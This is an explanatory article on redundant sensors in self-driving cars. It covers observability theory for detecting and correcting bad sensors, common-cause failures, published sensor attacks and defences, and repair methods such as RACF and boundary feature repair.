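A state is observable if software can work it out from a series of readings and a motion model like this one. One distance sensor is enough to make both distance and speed observable. If it reads 25 m and then 23.5 m 0.1 s later, the object is closing at 15 m/s. A sensor that measures only speed can't determine the distance, because it reads 15 m/s whether the object started 25 m or 42 m away.

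A system is "s-sparse observable" if its state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that software can always recover the true state with up to s bad sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) show in *On Redundant Observability* that s-sparse observability is enough to detect up to s bad sensors. With the same set of sensors, software can therefore detect twice as many bad sensors as it can correct for.

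The proof again uses two situations with identical readings. If the sensors left after removing some set of 2s can't distinguish state 1 from state 2, the removed sensors can be split into groups A and B of s each. In the first situation, state 1 is true, and group A is bad and reports what it would read in state 2. In the second, state 2 is true, and group B is bad and reports what it would read in state 1.

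The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two explanations fit the readings, each with at most s corrupted sensors. Together they include at most 2s corrupted sensors, so the remaining sensors are sound under both. If the remaining sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Three distance sensors pass this test for s = 1, because any one of them can determine both distance and speed after the other two have gone. If a speed-only sensor replaces one of them, the set fails, because removing both distance sensors leaves no way to find the distance. These readings show the problem:

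| Sensor | Start | After 0.1 s | After 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (distance) | 42 m | 40.5 m | 39 m |
| Lidar (distance) | 25 m | 23.5 m | 22 m |
| Speed-only sensor | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |

Either the camera or the lidar is wrong, and the speed sensor cannot show which, because its reading is consistent with both. The speed sensor would help with a cruder fault. If the camera had frozen at 42 m, its readings would imply a speed of zero, and the camera could be right only if both the lidar and the speed sensor were wrong. Frozen images are a common fault, but an attacker who knows the rule can make the false distance shrink at the right speed.

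Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, connect state estimation with corrupted sensors to error-correcting codes, which protect stored and transmitted data. They treat each sensor's series of readings as one symbol in a message. Let D be the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between any two possible states. Without noise, the system can detect up to D − 1 bad sensors and correct fewer than D/2.

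| Sensors | D | Bad sensors it can detect | Bad sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distance sensors | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two distance sensors, one speed sensor | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One position sensor, two speed sensors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mishra's example with five sensors | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the five-sensor example, one sensor gives the same reading in two states, so only the other four distinguish those states. If two of those four are bad, the readings fit both states equally well. The system then can't correct the two bad sensors, although counting all five sensors would lead one to expect that it could.

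The row with one position sensor matches a ground vehicle used as a test case in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014). The vehicle had GPS for position and two motor encoders for speed. The simulated attacker alternated between the encoders, corrupting the readings with random noise, a sudden jump followed by a steady drift, or a replay of old speeds. The software identified the bad encoder and estimated both position and speed. But by the paper's own definition, it could not have reliably detected a false GPS position. Shifting every GPS reading by 10 m leaves the speed unchanged, so the readings from both encoders would still be consistent with the false position.

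Finding the bad sensors can take a lot of computation, because the software may have to test every group that could be sound. With five sensors and two bad ones, Mishra's team tested all ten groups of three, and only the sound group passed. With 15 sensors and five bad ones, there are 3,003 groups. This shouldn't matter much for a car with three or four sensors measuring the same distance. Engineers can check sparse observability when they design the car.

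### What the rule assumes

The rule needs an upper limit on the number of bad sensors, and the readings cannot prove that the limit is right. With three distance sensors, the limit has to be one. If each sensor were bad in 1% of frames, independently of the others, two or more would be bad in about 0.03% of frames, or 32 frames an hour at 30 frames a second. Any event that disables several sensors together would raise this number.

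Two bad sensors are less dangerous if their errors differ. If three sensors read 42 m, 31 m and 25 m, no two agree, so the car can at least detect that the readings are unreliable. Independent faults will rarely produce the same false distance, but an attacker who controls two sensors can make them agree.

The proofs by Shoukry and Tabuada and by Mishra's team also assume that the same sensors stay bad throughout the period under study. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), still concentrates on this special case. If mud hides the object from the camera during the first half-second and the radar loses it during the next, only one sensor is bad at any moment, but both count as bad over the full second, so s is 2. A shorter period avoids this but leaves fewer readings to average.

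Because sensors are noisy, the car has to allow for some disagreement between working ones. If every working sensor is within 0.5 m of the true distance, two of them can differ by 1 m. A bad sensor can then be up to 1.5 m out and still be within 1 m of a working one. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that, in more general systems, an attack that raises no alarm must be too small to distinguish from noise or other disturbances. A car at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, so an error of that size is tolerable in most situations. But a camera's distance estimate can easily be several metres out, so a car that uses one has to allow for more disagreement, and a much larger error can go undetected.

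Mishra's team deals with random noise by testing pairs of sensors over time. When one of three sensors may be bad, the software runs a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings with a motion model, on each pair. It then looks for a pair whose readings stay consistent with the filter's estimate. The guarantee requires a "large enough" number of readings, but a car with 0.4 seconds left before it must brake gets only 12 frames.

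Even a car that correctly identifies which sensors to trust can't restore the accuracy of the full set. Mishra and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error than that of the least accurate group of sensors an attack could leave uncorrupted. If the lidar is corrupted, for example, the car has to rely on the camera and radar.

Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the software has a model of how the state evolves and receives every control input. A car can measure its own steering and braking, but it can't measure what another driver is about to do. If a vehicle ahead unexpectedly brakes at 6 m/s², a prediction that assumed constant speed will be off by 3 m after one second, and any check that relies on the prediction must tolerate at least that much error. Kim's team extends the rule to a class of nonlinear systems, which covers more complicated motion, but the software still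 needs the equations. Three distance sensors that measure at the same instant can reject a bad reading by majority vote without any motion model, which makes them much more dependable than a mixture of distance and speed sensors.

Sensors can correct one another only if they measure the same object at the same time. Possenti's taxonomy of sensor faults includes timing mismatches between sensors. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its lidar reading is 0.1 seconds older than its radar reading, the two will differ by 1.5 m for a stationary object and by 3 m for a car approaching at the same speed. Vibration and heat can also gradually change where one sensor points relative to another. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 40 m away by 0.7 m sideways, more than the width of a pedestrian. The software may then treat one pedestrian as two objects, each detected by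 only one sensor.

Two sensor readings that differ may both be correct. If the radar detects a pedestrian at 25 m and the camera detects a van behind them at 42 m, discarding either reading would remove a real object from the car's model of the road.

### Spare sensors for distance but not for colour

Because the rule applies to each piece of information separately, the total number of sensors on a car says little about what it can correct. Radar, for example, measures relative speed as well as distance, as Possenti and colleagues note. For a car with one camera, one lidar and one radar facing forward, the count looks roughly like this:

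| Information | Sources | If one source may be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a vehicle | Camera, lidar, radar | Can correct |
| Speed of a vehicle | Radar directly; camera and lidar from successive readings | Can correct if the motion model holds |
| Colour of a traffic light | Camera | Can't detect |
| Words on a temporary sign | Camera | Can't detect |

Lidar and radar may find a traffic light's housing and confirm its position, but neither the housing nor its position shows whether the light is red or green. A car can therefore have two backup sensors for distance but none for colour, and misreading the colour could send it into crossing traffic.

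The sensor suites in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) show that the total number of sensors can be misleading. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses 11 cameras and treats the cameras and the radar-lidar combination as two independent subsystems. If a whole subsystem can fail, comparing the two can reveal a false distance but not which subsystem is right. Radar and lidar can't help identify the colour of a traffic light ahead, and most of the 11 cameras point away from it.

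Overlapping cameras are the most direct substitute. With two cameras on the same traffic light, the car can detect that one has the wrong colour, and with three it can correct the error. Separate lenses protect well against mud on one camera, but less well against low sun, which can blind them all at once. The car could also treat any disagreement as a red light. This is usually safer, though a sudden stop at a green light can cause a rear-end crash.

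A stored map can show where the traffic lights are and which lanes they control. If the camera finds no light at a junction where the map has one, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. The map can't supply the light's current colour. It is a much better substitute for the camera when the information is permanent, such as a stop sign or a speed limit, as long as roadworks haven't changed the layout since the last update.

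Some traffic lights also broadcast their current phase by radio. The message doesn't depend on a clean lens, so it counts as a separate source for the colour. A car with one camera can use it to detect a false colour, and a car with two cameras then has the three sources it needs to correct one. But only some junctions have the equipment, and the message may be late or forged. The car also has to match the message to its lane, because the phase of a left-turn signal doesn't apply to a car going straight on.

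### Why software can still repair a single camera

Software repairs images from single cameras, although by this rule one sensor can't even detect its own corruption. The rule applies to a sensor whose entire output may be false, but most repairs start from an image in which some pixels are still good. Many also use a mask that marks the bad ones.

The counting rule also applies to pixels. A 3 × 3 window on plain asphalt contains nine measurements of nearly the same brightness. Since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1, a median filter can correct up to four bad pixels even if their locations are unknown. This is why it removed two black specks in the earlier example but failed with five. If a mask marks the bad pixels, they become erasures, and one good pixel is enough to fill in the other eight. The filter erases a thin pole because the pixels in the window don't all measure the same surface.

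Frames from one camera can also serve as separate measurements. If radio interference spoils two frames out of five, a majority vote can still reject them, provided the software can account for the motion between frames. Frames can't be counted separately under Shoukry and Tabuada's rule, which assumes that a bad sensor can falsify every reading it produces. Mud that stays on the lens comes close to that worst case because it spoils the same part of all five frames.

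A mask doesn't help if solid mud hides the whole pedestrian, because none of the remaining pixels record them. Doubling the camera's resolution in both directions wouldn't help either, because the mud would cover four times as many pixels.

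## When redundant sensors fail together

In a system with three sensors, two can outvote a faulty third only if both are working correctly. Suppose two sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour of driving. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, that chance rises to about 1 in 200,000, roughly 500 times higher.

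Engineers call this the beta-factor model. If p is one sensor's failure probability and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

In the example, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is 0.000000009, so almost every double failure comes from the shared cause. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one double failure every 100 days if the sensors failed independently, but five a day if β were 5%.

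A third sensor barely helps if the same cause disables it too. The chance of losing all three stays at about 1 in 200,000, whereas it would fall to 1 in a trillion if the sensors failed independently. Making each sensor ten times more reliable cuts double failures only tenfold, instead of the hundredfold cut that independent failures would give. To make shared double failures as rare as coincidental ones, engineers would have to reduce β, the fraction of a sensor's failures that come from a shared cause, to about 0.01%.

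IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score a design on factors such as whether the sensors have separate cables and use different technology, and the score corresponds to a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. The car industry's ISO 26262, which grew out of that standard, requires engineers to look for shared causes but accepts a qualitative analysis.

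A fixed β describes a blown fuse better than it describes fog, because fog makes misses more likely but not certain. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 0.1% of frames in clear weather and 20% in fog, and 5% of driving is in fog. Each sensor then misses the pedestrian in 1.1% of frames on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 1 frame out of 500, whereas multiplying the averages gives 1 in 8,300. Replacing the lidar with a radar that misses 0.1% of frames in all weather reduces the rate of joint misses to about 1 in 91,000.

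*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) models a similar pair of sensors with a causal network, using data that do not come from a real system. Hidden or small objects cause trouble for one sensor, and dense traffic or distant objects for the other. The two sensors may still fail together, because dense traffic also hides more objects. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that engineers can often remove shared hardware and software causes of failure. It says that using different physical principles reduces, but does not eliminate, the shared influences behind limits on what sensors can perceive.

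### What the sensors have in common

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, in which two causes interact. They consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under many single environmental conditions. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. They expect this assumption to be wrong more often for calibration, software and synergistic faults.

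Some shared causes make the sensors disagree, which at least gives the car a warning. Others leave them in agreement on a wrong answer:

| Shared cause | Example | Does comparing the sensors reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or light | Fog hides a pedestrian from camera and lidar | Not if both miss the same person |
| Calibration | Heat shifts one sensor's aim relative to another's | Yes, once the shift exceeds normal noise |
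| Power | One supply feeds every sensor and fails | The loss is obvious, but no reading is left |
| Timing | All data arrive 0.1 s late | No: at 15 m/s, every sensor puts a stationary object 1.5 m too far away |
| Mounting | A knock turns a shared roof bar by one degree | No: every sensor shifts an object 40 m away by 0.7 m |
| Combined fault | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which then condenses | Possibly, but the result may look like ordinary clutter |

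Separate mounts would keep one knock from shifting all the sensors together, but they make relative misalignment more likely because each sensor can move by itself. That is usually preferable, since the car can detect relative misalignment by comparing sensors. Slow drift is still hard to detect because each sensor appears to work normally while their alignment gradually worsens.

Combined faults also complicate the safety analysis. A cracked lens falls under ISO 26262 and condensation under ISO 21448, so engineers who analyze them separately could judge each one minor. Possenti's team suggests that detectors designed for single faults may miss such combinations.

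These are mostly arguments, not test results. The team released software that adds faults to recorded driving data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They showed examples on a single frame from each sensor, but didn't run an object detector or a fusion system on the altered data. The software also processes each sensor's data separately, so users who want to simulate an event that affects several sensors have to line up the faults across them.

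The severity levels are not calibrated against real damaged sensors. At the most extreme setting, a timing fault delivers camera frames 0.8 seconds late and radar frames 2 seconds late. In a car approaching a stationary object at 15 m/s, these delays would make the object appear 12 m and 30 m too far away, respectively. The severity levels don't show how often such delays occur on the road. The case for shared timing and mounting errors is still strong because it follows from simple geometry. The case for synergistic faults is weaker because the team derived them by pairing single faults rather than observing them in cars.

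### Several lidars, or sensors of different kinds

A second sensor of the same kind is easy to use because its data have the same form as the first's. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025), Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues simulated a car with one, two or three lidars on its roof. The two-lidar car had them stacked vertically, about 7 cm apart. The three-lidar car had one in the center and one 55 cm to each side.

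The team generated 3,115 street scenes and altered only the central lidar's data. One attack moved up to 400 of the points on an object 1 to 3 m away from where they belonged, which scrambled its shape. The other deleted every point in a sector up to 40 degrees wide. Autoware, an open-source driving system, merged the points from all the lidars and passed them to an object detector. The table shows how much the extra lidars reduced the attacks' success rate:

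| Object and attack | Two lidars | Three lidars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, points moved | 75% | 83% |
| Vehicle, sector deleted | 65% | 83% |
| Pedestrian, points moved | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrian, sector deleted | 55% | 75% |

When the attack moved 400 points, recall for vehicles fell to about 30% with one lidar but stayed above 99% with two or three. The results for pedestrians mean little, because the detector found fewer than 5% of them with one lidar even without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the detector's training data and the simulated people.

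By the counting rule, two sensors are not enough to correct one bad reading whose source is unknown. They helped here because their data were merged rather than put to a vote. The merged data include every point from the untouched lidar, so the car often still has enough points to recognise a vehicle that the attack tried to hide. But merging also keeps any false points, so it should protect much less well against an attack that adds a car that isn't there, which the experiment didn't test.

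It also didn't test an attack on several lidars at once. Lee's team notes that an attacker would need separate equipment for every lidar that has the object in view, and found no published attack that had coordinated equipment in this way. The team edited recorded data on a computer and assumed that a real attacker could produce the same changes.

Sensors of different kinds protect against other events:

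| Event | Several lidars | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on one lidar | The other lidars still work | The camera and radar still work |
| False signals aimed at one lidar | The other lidars still work | The camera and radar still work |
| Thick fog | All may fail | The radar should still work |
| Strong light from ahead | All that face it may fail | The camera and lidar may fail, but the radar should work |
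| A firmware error in one lidar model | All may fail if they are the same model | Only the lidar fails |
| Delay on a shared data link | All are late | All are late |

The right-hand column shows which sensors can still supply data, but the car may not use that data well. A radar that still works in fog prevents a crash only if the fusion software gives its readings enough weight.

### How one car coped with faulty sensors

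In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults in Baidu Apollo, a driving system that mainly combines cameras and lidar. They tested each fault in 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the whole set ten times, using a search program to adjust each fault and find settings that caused trouble. They counted a violation only if the car drove safely in the same scenario without the fault.

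| Camera fault | Average violations | Lidar fault | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilted housing | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Displaced housing | 90.6 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Dust | 1.8 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Mist | 0.2 | Faulty internal circuits | 51.0 |

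The lidar compensated well for slight camera faults such as dust and mist, but the camera could rarely compensate for a lidar fault. Apollo relied on the lidar to locate obstacles, so when the lidar was tilted, the obstacle positions were wrong even though the camera worked perfectly.

The lidar, however, couldn't replace the camera for recognising colour. A reddish shift in the image made Apollo classify green lights as red and stop at junctions. A yellowish shift made it classify a yellow light as green and drive on.

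The search program looked for damaging settings, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. Violations included collisions, speeding, running red lights, blocking other traffic and not reaching the destination, and the team did not assess how serious each one was. The counts also depended on how a fault was modelled. In the same scenarios, the team's version of misaligned sensors caused 95.9 violations, while an older benchmark's version caused 52.5.

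Tian and colleagues considered simultaneous faults rare and mostly injected faults one at a time, but they also tested pairs with a common environmental cause. Rain on both the lens and the lidar caused 38.7 violations, compared with 10.2 for raindrops on the lens alone. Strong light overexposed the camera and reduced the lidar's range and point density, and the combination significantly increased the number of violations. Most partial losses in one sensor left usable data in the other, but strong light removed much of the same information from both.

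The team then tried some of the simulated violations on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. On average, they reproduced 60% of the selected cases with a partly covered lens, 82% with a tilted lidar and 92% with strong light on both sensors. This is good evidence that the simulation resembles the real car, but they chose only cases that had already failed in simulation, so the 92% doesn't measure how likely a car is to fail when the sun is low.

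### Attacks that get through fusion

In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that one object could mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time. According to Tian's team, they altered the surface of a three-dimensional object and simulated the images and lidar points it would produce. The driving system failed to detect the object and crashed. The two sensors use different physics, but both measure the same surface, so a change to its shape affects them both. In such an attack, the sensors work properly and their readings agree.

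A second approach, from Duke University, corrupts only the lidar but keeps its data consistent with the camera's. Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022) reports that a few false lidar points in front of or behind a nearby car could shift its estimated position by several metres. False points in earlier attacks had often conflicted with the camera image, but the Duke points didn't, because they lay within the narrow pyramid of space that the camera sees as one object.

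A camera measures direction much better than distance. With the example camera's focal length of about 1,370 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 62 pixels wide at 40 m. If false points put it at 34 m, those 62 pixels would correspond to a car 1.5 m wide. That is narrow but possible, so the error would probably pass a check on the car's size. If the false distance also changes over time, the software may register the car as braking or speeding up.

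Two cameras side by side can measure distance from the small difference between their views. If they are 30 cm apart, the car's image shifts by 10.3 pixels at 40 m and would shift by 12.1 pixels at 34 m, so detecting the attack requires matching the images to within about 2 pixels. The Duke researchers recommended such stereo cameras, but said nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the cameras agreed with the lidar, or what to do if they didn't. They also suggested that nearby cars could share data. Radar should help for the same reason as stereo cameras, since it measures distance directly.

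False data from a single sensor can also distort the fused result when that sensor has the most influence. Fusion software often averages the sensors' estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to the square of its assumed error. Suppose the assumed position error is 0.1 m for GPS and 0.3 m for lidar. The GPS then gets 90% of the weight, so a false GPS shift of 2 m moves the combined position by 1.8 m, even if the lidar is correct.

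*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies an earlier attack that exploits moments like this. False GPS data alone could push the estimated position far enough sideways to send a car off the road, even though the system also used lidar and inertial sensors. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on 562 recorded stretches of driving when its settings were tuned to each one.

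Their defence compares the fused position with the car's position between the lane markings, as seen by a camera. At each step i, it updates a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

Here rᵢ is the difference between the two sideways positions and b is an allowance for normal disagreement. If b is 0.6 m, a steady difference of 0.8 m adds 0.2 m to the total at every step. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Differences smaller than b bring the total back towards zero, so a brief error has no lasting effect.

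This check caught the attack on every recording without a false alarm. On average, it did so before the car had drifted half a metre. The two positions differed by less than 0.6 m in normal driving, while the attack had to move the car at least 1.3 m, which left a comfortable margin. A check based on the car's expected motion did only slightly better than guessing. The camera was useful partly because its lane measurement was not part of the fused estimate that the GPS had corrupted. However, the camera needs visible lane markings, which an attacker may also be able to interfere with, so Shen and colleagues limit the influence of whichever source is pulling the car further off centre.

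Recent results suggest that the uneven influence of different sensors remains a problem. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou (2026) tested five methods that combine cameras with radar to detect objects or estimate depth. Moderate changes to the camera data severely degraded performance on both tasks, while changes to the radar data had smaller effects, particularly on object detection.

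This difference may arise because the radar data is harder to corrupt in a damaging way, or because the methods use radar so little that corrupting it hardly matters. The second explanation would be a problem for a car with a dirty camera, because the software would also make little use of the radar when the radar was right. Apollo had the opposite weakness, since it relied more on lidar than on its camera. We therefore can't tell which sensor a car will follow when its sensors disagree just from knowing that it has more than one.

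### Whether fusion makes attacks harder

Defenders of fusion can fairly reply that it is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't stop them all, and there is good evidence that it often does make them harder. In the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a printed patch that hides an object from a camera leads to a collision only if the car relies on the camera alone, and false lidar points cause braking only if the lidar dominates the fused result. Hiding an object from both sensors is possible, but the attack has to work in nearly every frame at close range.

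But how much harder an attack becomes depends on its aim and on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose an attacker can corrupt the camera's view of an object with a probability of 60% and the lidar's with a probability of 30%, independently. The chances of fooling the whole car are then:

| The car reacts to an object if | Hiding a real object | Adding a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports it | 18% | 72% |
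| Both sensors report it | 72% | 18% |

The first rule protects the pedestrian, but makes it easier to trick the car into braking for nothing than with either sensor alone. The second prevents most false braking, but lets an attacker hide the pedestrian by corrupting only one sensor. The first rule is usually safer. The multiplication behind the 18% is invalid if one specially shaped object fools both sensors, because the attacker then has to succeed only once.

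Miroslav Pajic, who led the Duke research, thought it unlikely that anyone would set up lasers to attack ordinary cars on a motorway. He saw a much greater risk to valuable military vehicles, and to ordinary cars if hackers could insert the false points without a laser and attack many cars at once. So the extra cost probably deters someone who wants to harm a random driver, but it protects less against a well-funded attacker with a particular target, or against a method that is expensive to develop but cheap to repeat.

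Making attacks harder also doesn't prevent accidental faults, such as low sun affecting both the camera and the lidar. For these faults, the important number is how often one cause affects both sensors. The Apollo tests can't measure it because they begin with the fault already present. To estimate β, engineers would need long records of ordinary driving that show when each sensor failed and whether the others were working at the time.

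## Using a second sensor to decide when to repair the first

A second sensor can reveal a camera error even if it is too coarse to replace the camera. Suppose a cheap ranging sensor is accurate to within 5 m. Braking based on its readings alone would be imprecise, because the example car travels 5 m in a third of a second. But if the camera's estimate of the distance to a parked car is 54 m and the ranging sensor's is 40 m, the camera's estimate must be off by at least 9 m, provided the ranging sensor is working properly.

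Single-sensor correction can produce a precise value, but the car often can't tell whether the repair was needed or has made things worse. The quality gate in *REVIVE* compared each repair with a clean frame, which a car on the road doesn't have. A second sensor can be used to check the repair instead, while the camera's own data supply the corrected value.

### Correcting one distance

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, built such a system for a small car with a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour, and a lidar that scans in a single plane. Software outlines an object in the image, such as a stop sign, and takes the median depth inside the outline as its distance d. For each new reading, the system then goes through five steps:

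1. *Forecast.* Chronos, a large network already trained to predict many kinds of time series, takes the recent distances and generates several possible continuations. Their mean and spread show what to expect.
2. *Correct.* A tiny network with 921 adjustable parameters uses the forecast and the current reading to calculate a correction Δ. The repaired distance is d + Δ.
3. *Compare.* The software converts the lidar's range ℓ to the camera's scale as αℓ + β, with α and β fitted to trustworthy readings. The residual is r = |d − (αℓ + β)|.
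4. *Set the gate.* The gate is w = ((r − τ₁)/(τ₂ − τ₁))^γ, where τ₁ and τ₂ are a lower and an upper threshold. The software sets w to 0 if r is below τ₁ and to 1 if it is above τ₂.
5. *Blend.* The output is (1 − w)d + w(d + Δ).

Suppose the camera reads 2.0 m and the converted lidar reading is 1.7 m. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 m and an exponent γ of 1, the residual is 0.3 m and w = (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. If the repaired distance is 1.75 m, the output is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 1.875 m. A lidar reading of 1.95 m would close the gate and leave the output at the camera's 2.0 m, while a reading of 1.4 m would open it fully and give 1.75 m.

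A half-open gate is a compromise. If the object is at 1.7 m, the output is 17.5 cm too far, compared with 30 cm for the camera alone. If the camera was right, the output is 12.5 cm too short.

The lidar only controls how much of the repair to use. Its reading isn't included in the blend because the team got large, unstable errors when they tried to predict the camera's distance directly from the lidar's. They attributed these errors to the sensors' different geometry and to noise in locating the object.

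Training penalises the small network for changing clean readings and for making unnecessarily large corrections. It also penalises repaired distances that stay far from the lidar's when the two sensors disagree, or that change faster or slower than the car's speed implies. In an ablation test under strong corruption, the penalty on large corrections produced most of the improvement, reducing the error in the repaired distances from 0.588 with the first penalty alone to 0.393. Adding the other two penalties reduced it to 0.362.

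### What the indoor tests found

Tsai's team recorded 67,821 samples on 13 indoor drives at up to 2 m/s. They then corrupted the camera data at three strengths by shifting some distances, lowering the camera's confidence or blacking out its readings. The table gives the root-mean-square error under the strongest corruption. The paper states no unit for these errors, but its distances are in metres.

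| Source of the distance | Error |
|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 0.600 |
| Chronos forecast alone | 0.503 |
| Kalman filter | 0.450 |
| RACF | 0.323 |

RACF also did better under weak corruption, with an error of 0.111 against 0.229 for the forecast.

The lidar scored poorly against the undamaged camera reading, which the team treated as the truth, so any lasting difference between the two sensors counts as lidar error. If the lidar typically differed from an undamaged camera by 0.6 m even after conversion, thresholds like those in the worked example would keep the gate open much of the time. But a few large errors could also explain the score. If one lidar reading in 25 were off by 3 m and the rest were perfect, the root-mean-square error would be 0.6 m.

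In the braking trials, the car had to stop at a stop sign while an adversarial patch suppressed detection of the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds. Late braking counted as a failure.

| Condition | Successful stops | Mean braking delay when successful |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack without RACF | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack with RACF | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

This is a large improvement, although 24 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 61% to 92%. The number of trials is also slightly unclear, since the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20.

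Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that lasted the full 3 seconds. The forecast covers 16 readings, or 0.32 seconds. In that time, the indoor car travels 64 cm at its top speed of 2 m/s. The example car, at 15 m/s, travels 4.8 m in that time and would travel 45 m in 3 seconds. The team ran the software on a separate server, and each cycle took about 49 ms, during which the indoor car travels 10 cm and the example car 74 cm.

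The trials were also easier than the muddy-lens example because each attack began only after the camera had steadily detected the sign, which gave the forecaster a series of good distances to continue. If mud hides the pedestrian from the start, the camera provides no distances to forecast from or correct. The lidar might still detect something at 40 m, but RACF would have nothing to compare it with.

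### When the lidar is the bad sensor

Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but can't show which sensor is wrong. RACF assumes that the camera is at fault. Tsai and his co-authors corrupted only the camera, so their results don't show what happens when that assumption is false, though the formulas give some idea.

If the lidar reports a false distance and the camera is right, the residual opens the gate and the output depends on the repair. The damage may be small, because the network learned to leave normal-looking readings unchanged. However, training also rewarded repaired distances close to the lidar's whenever the two sensors' readings differed greatly, so the repair could move a correct camera reading towards the false lidar reading.

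If the lidar supplies no data, the software sets w to 1. A broken lidar cable would therefore switch the repair on permanently, with nothing left to check it. If both sensors are wrong by the same amount, the residual is zero, so the false distance passes through unchanged.

Lidar readings can be poor even without an attack. *DepthVision* (2025) mentions that range sensors can degrade on dark or poorly reflecting surfaces, so a lidar that is working properly may record few points from a pedestrian in a black coat.

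Working sensors also disagree often. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, without adding any corruption. Of 187,544 objects, both detectors found 37.8%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. The detectors disagreed on 34.5% of pedestrians, and both missed 37.1%. A gate that treated every disagreement as corruption would be open for about a third of pedestrians.

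The scoring explains part of this. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by more than 30% when viewed from above. For a pedestrian half a metre across, a distance error of 27 cm is enough to fail this test, and camera estimates are often off by more than that. The camera may therefore have detected many of the "lidar-only" pedestrians but placed them slightly wrong.

Still, the results suggest a better way to set a gate. When a car was within 30 m and returned at least 50 lidar points, both detectors found it 89% of the time, so a camera that misses such a car may be faulty. When a pedestrian or traffic cone returned fewer than five points, the camera detector was the only one to find it in 54 to 67% of cases. Which sensor to doubt when the two disagree therefore depends on the object's type, its distance and how many lidar points it returns.

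Cao and colleagues turned these patterns into a map of how reliable each sensor normally is at a given distance, direction and density of lidar points. They used it to adjust the weights in four existing fusion detectors, which raised mean average precision on ordinary data by a modest 0.1 to 1.3 points. The map describes what each sensor usually misses, so it can't show that a particular lens has become dirty.

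When two sensors disagree, past readings could also help decide which one to trust. Zhou proposes predicting the current scene from earlier fused data and the car's own motion, comparing each sensor's reading with the prediction, and giving less weight to the sensor that deviates more. Zhou presents this as a design for future work and did not test it.

Giving less weight to a sensor that deviates from the prediction should work well when a camera's distance estimate suddenly jumps from 25 m to 42 m. But it could fail badly when a child steps out from behind a van into the part of the view that mud covers. The prediction is an empty road, and the muddy camera's reading matches it. The radar correctly detects the child, so its reading deviates from the prediction and loses weight.

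### Repairing features before fusion

RACF corrects a single distance, whereas Boundary Feature Repair, the method in *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), corrects features, the arrays of numbers that a detector's early layers extract from each sensor's data. It does this just before the detector combines camera and lidar. The detector itself stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.

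For the camera, the repaired features are

C′ = C + γR(C)

where C is the original features, R is a small network and γ is a set of scale factors. (This γ has nothing to do with the exponent in RACF.) All the scale factors start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts R and γ to improve the frozen detector's results on corrupted data. The lidar branch constructs several alternative versions of its features and, at each location, adds a weighted mixture of their differences from the original.

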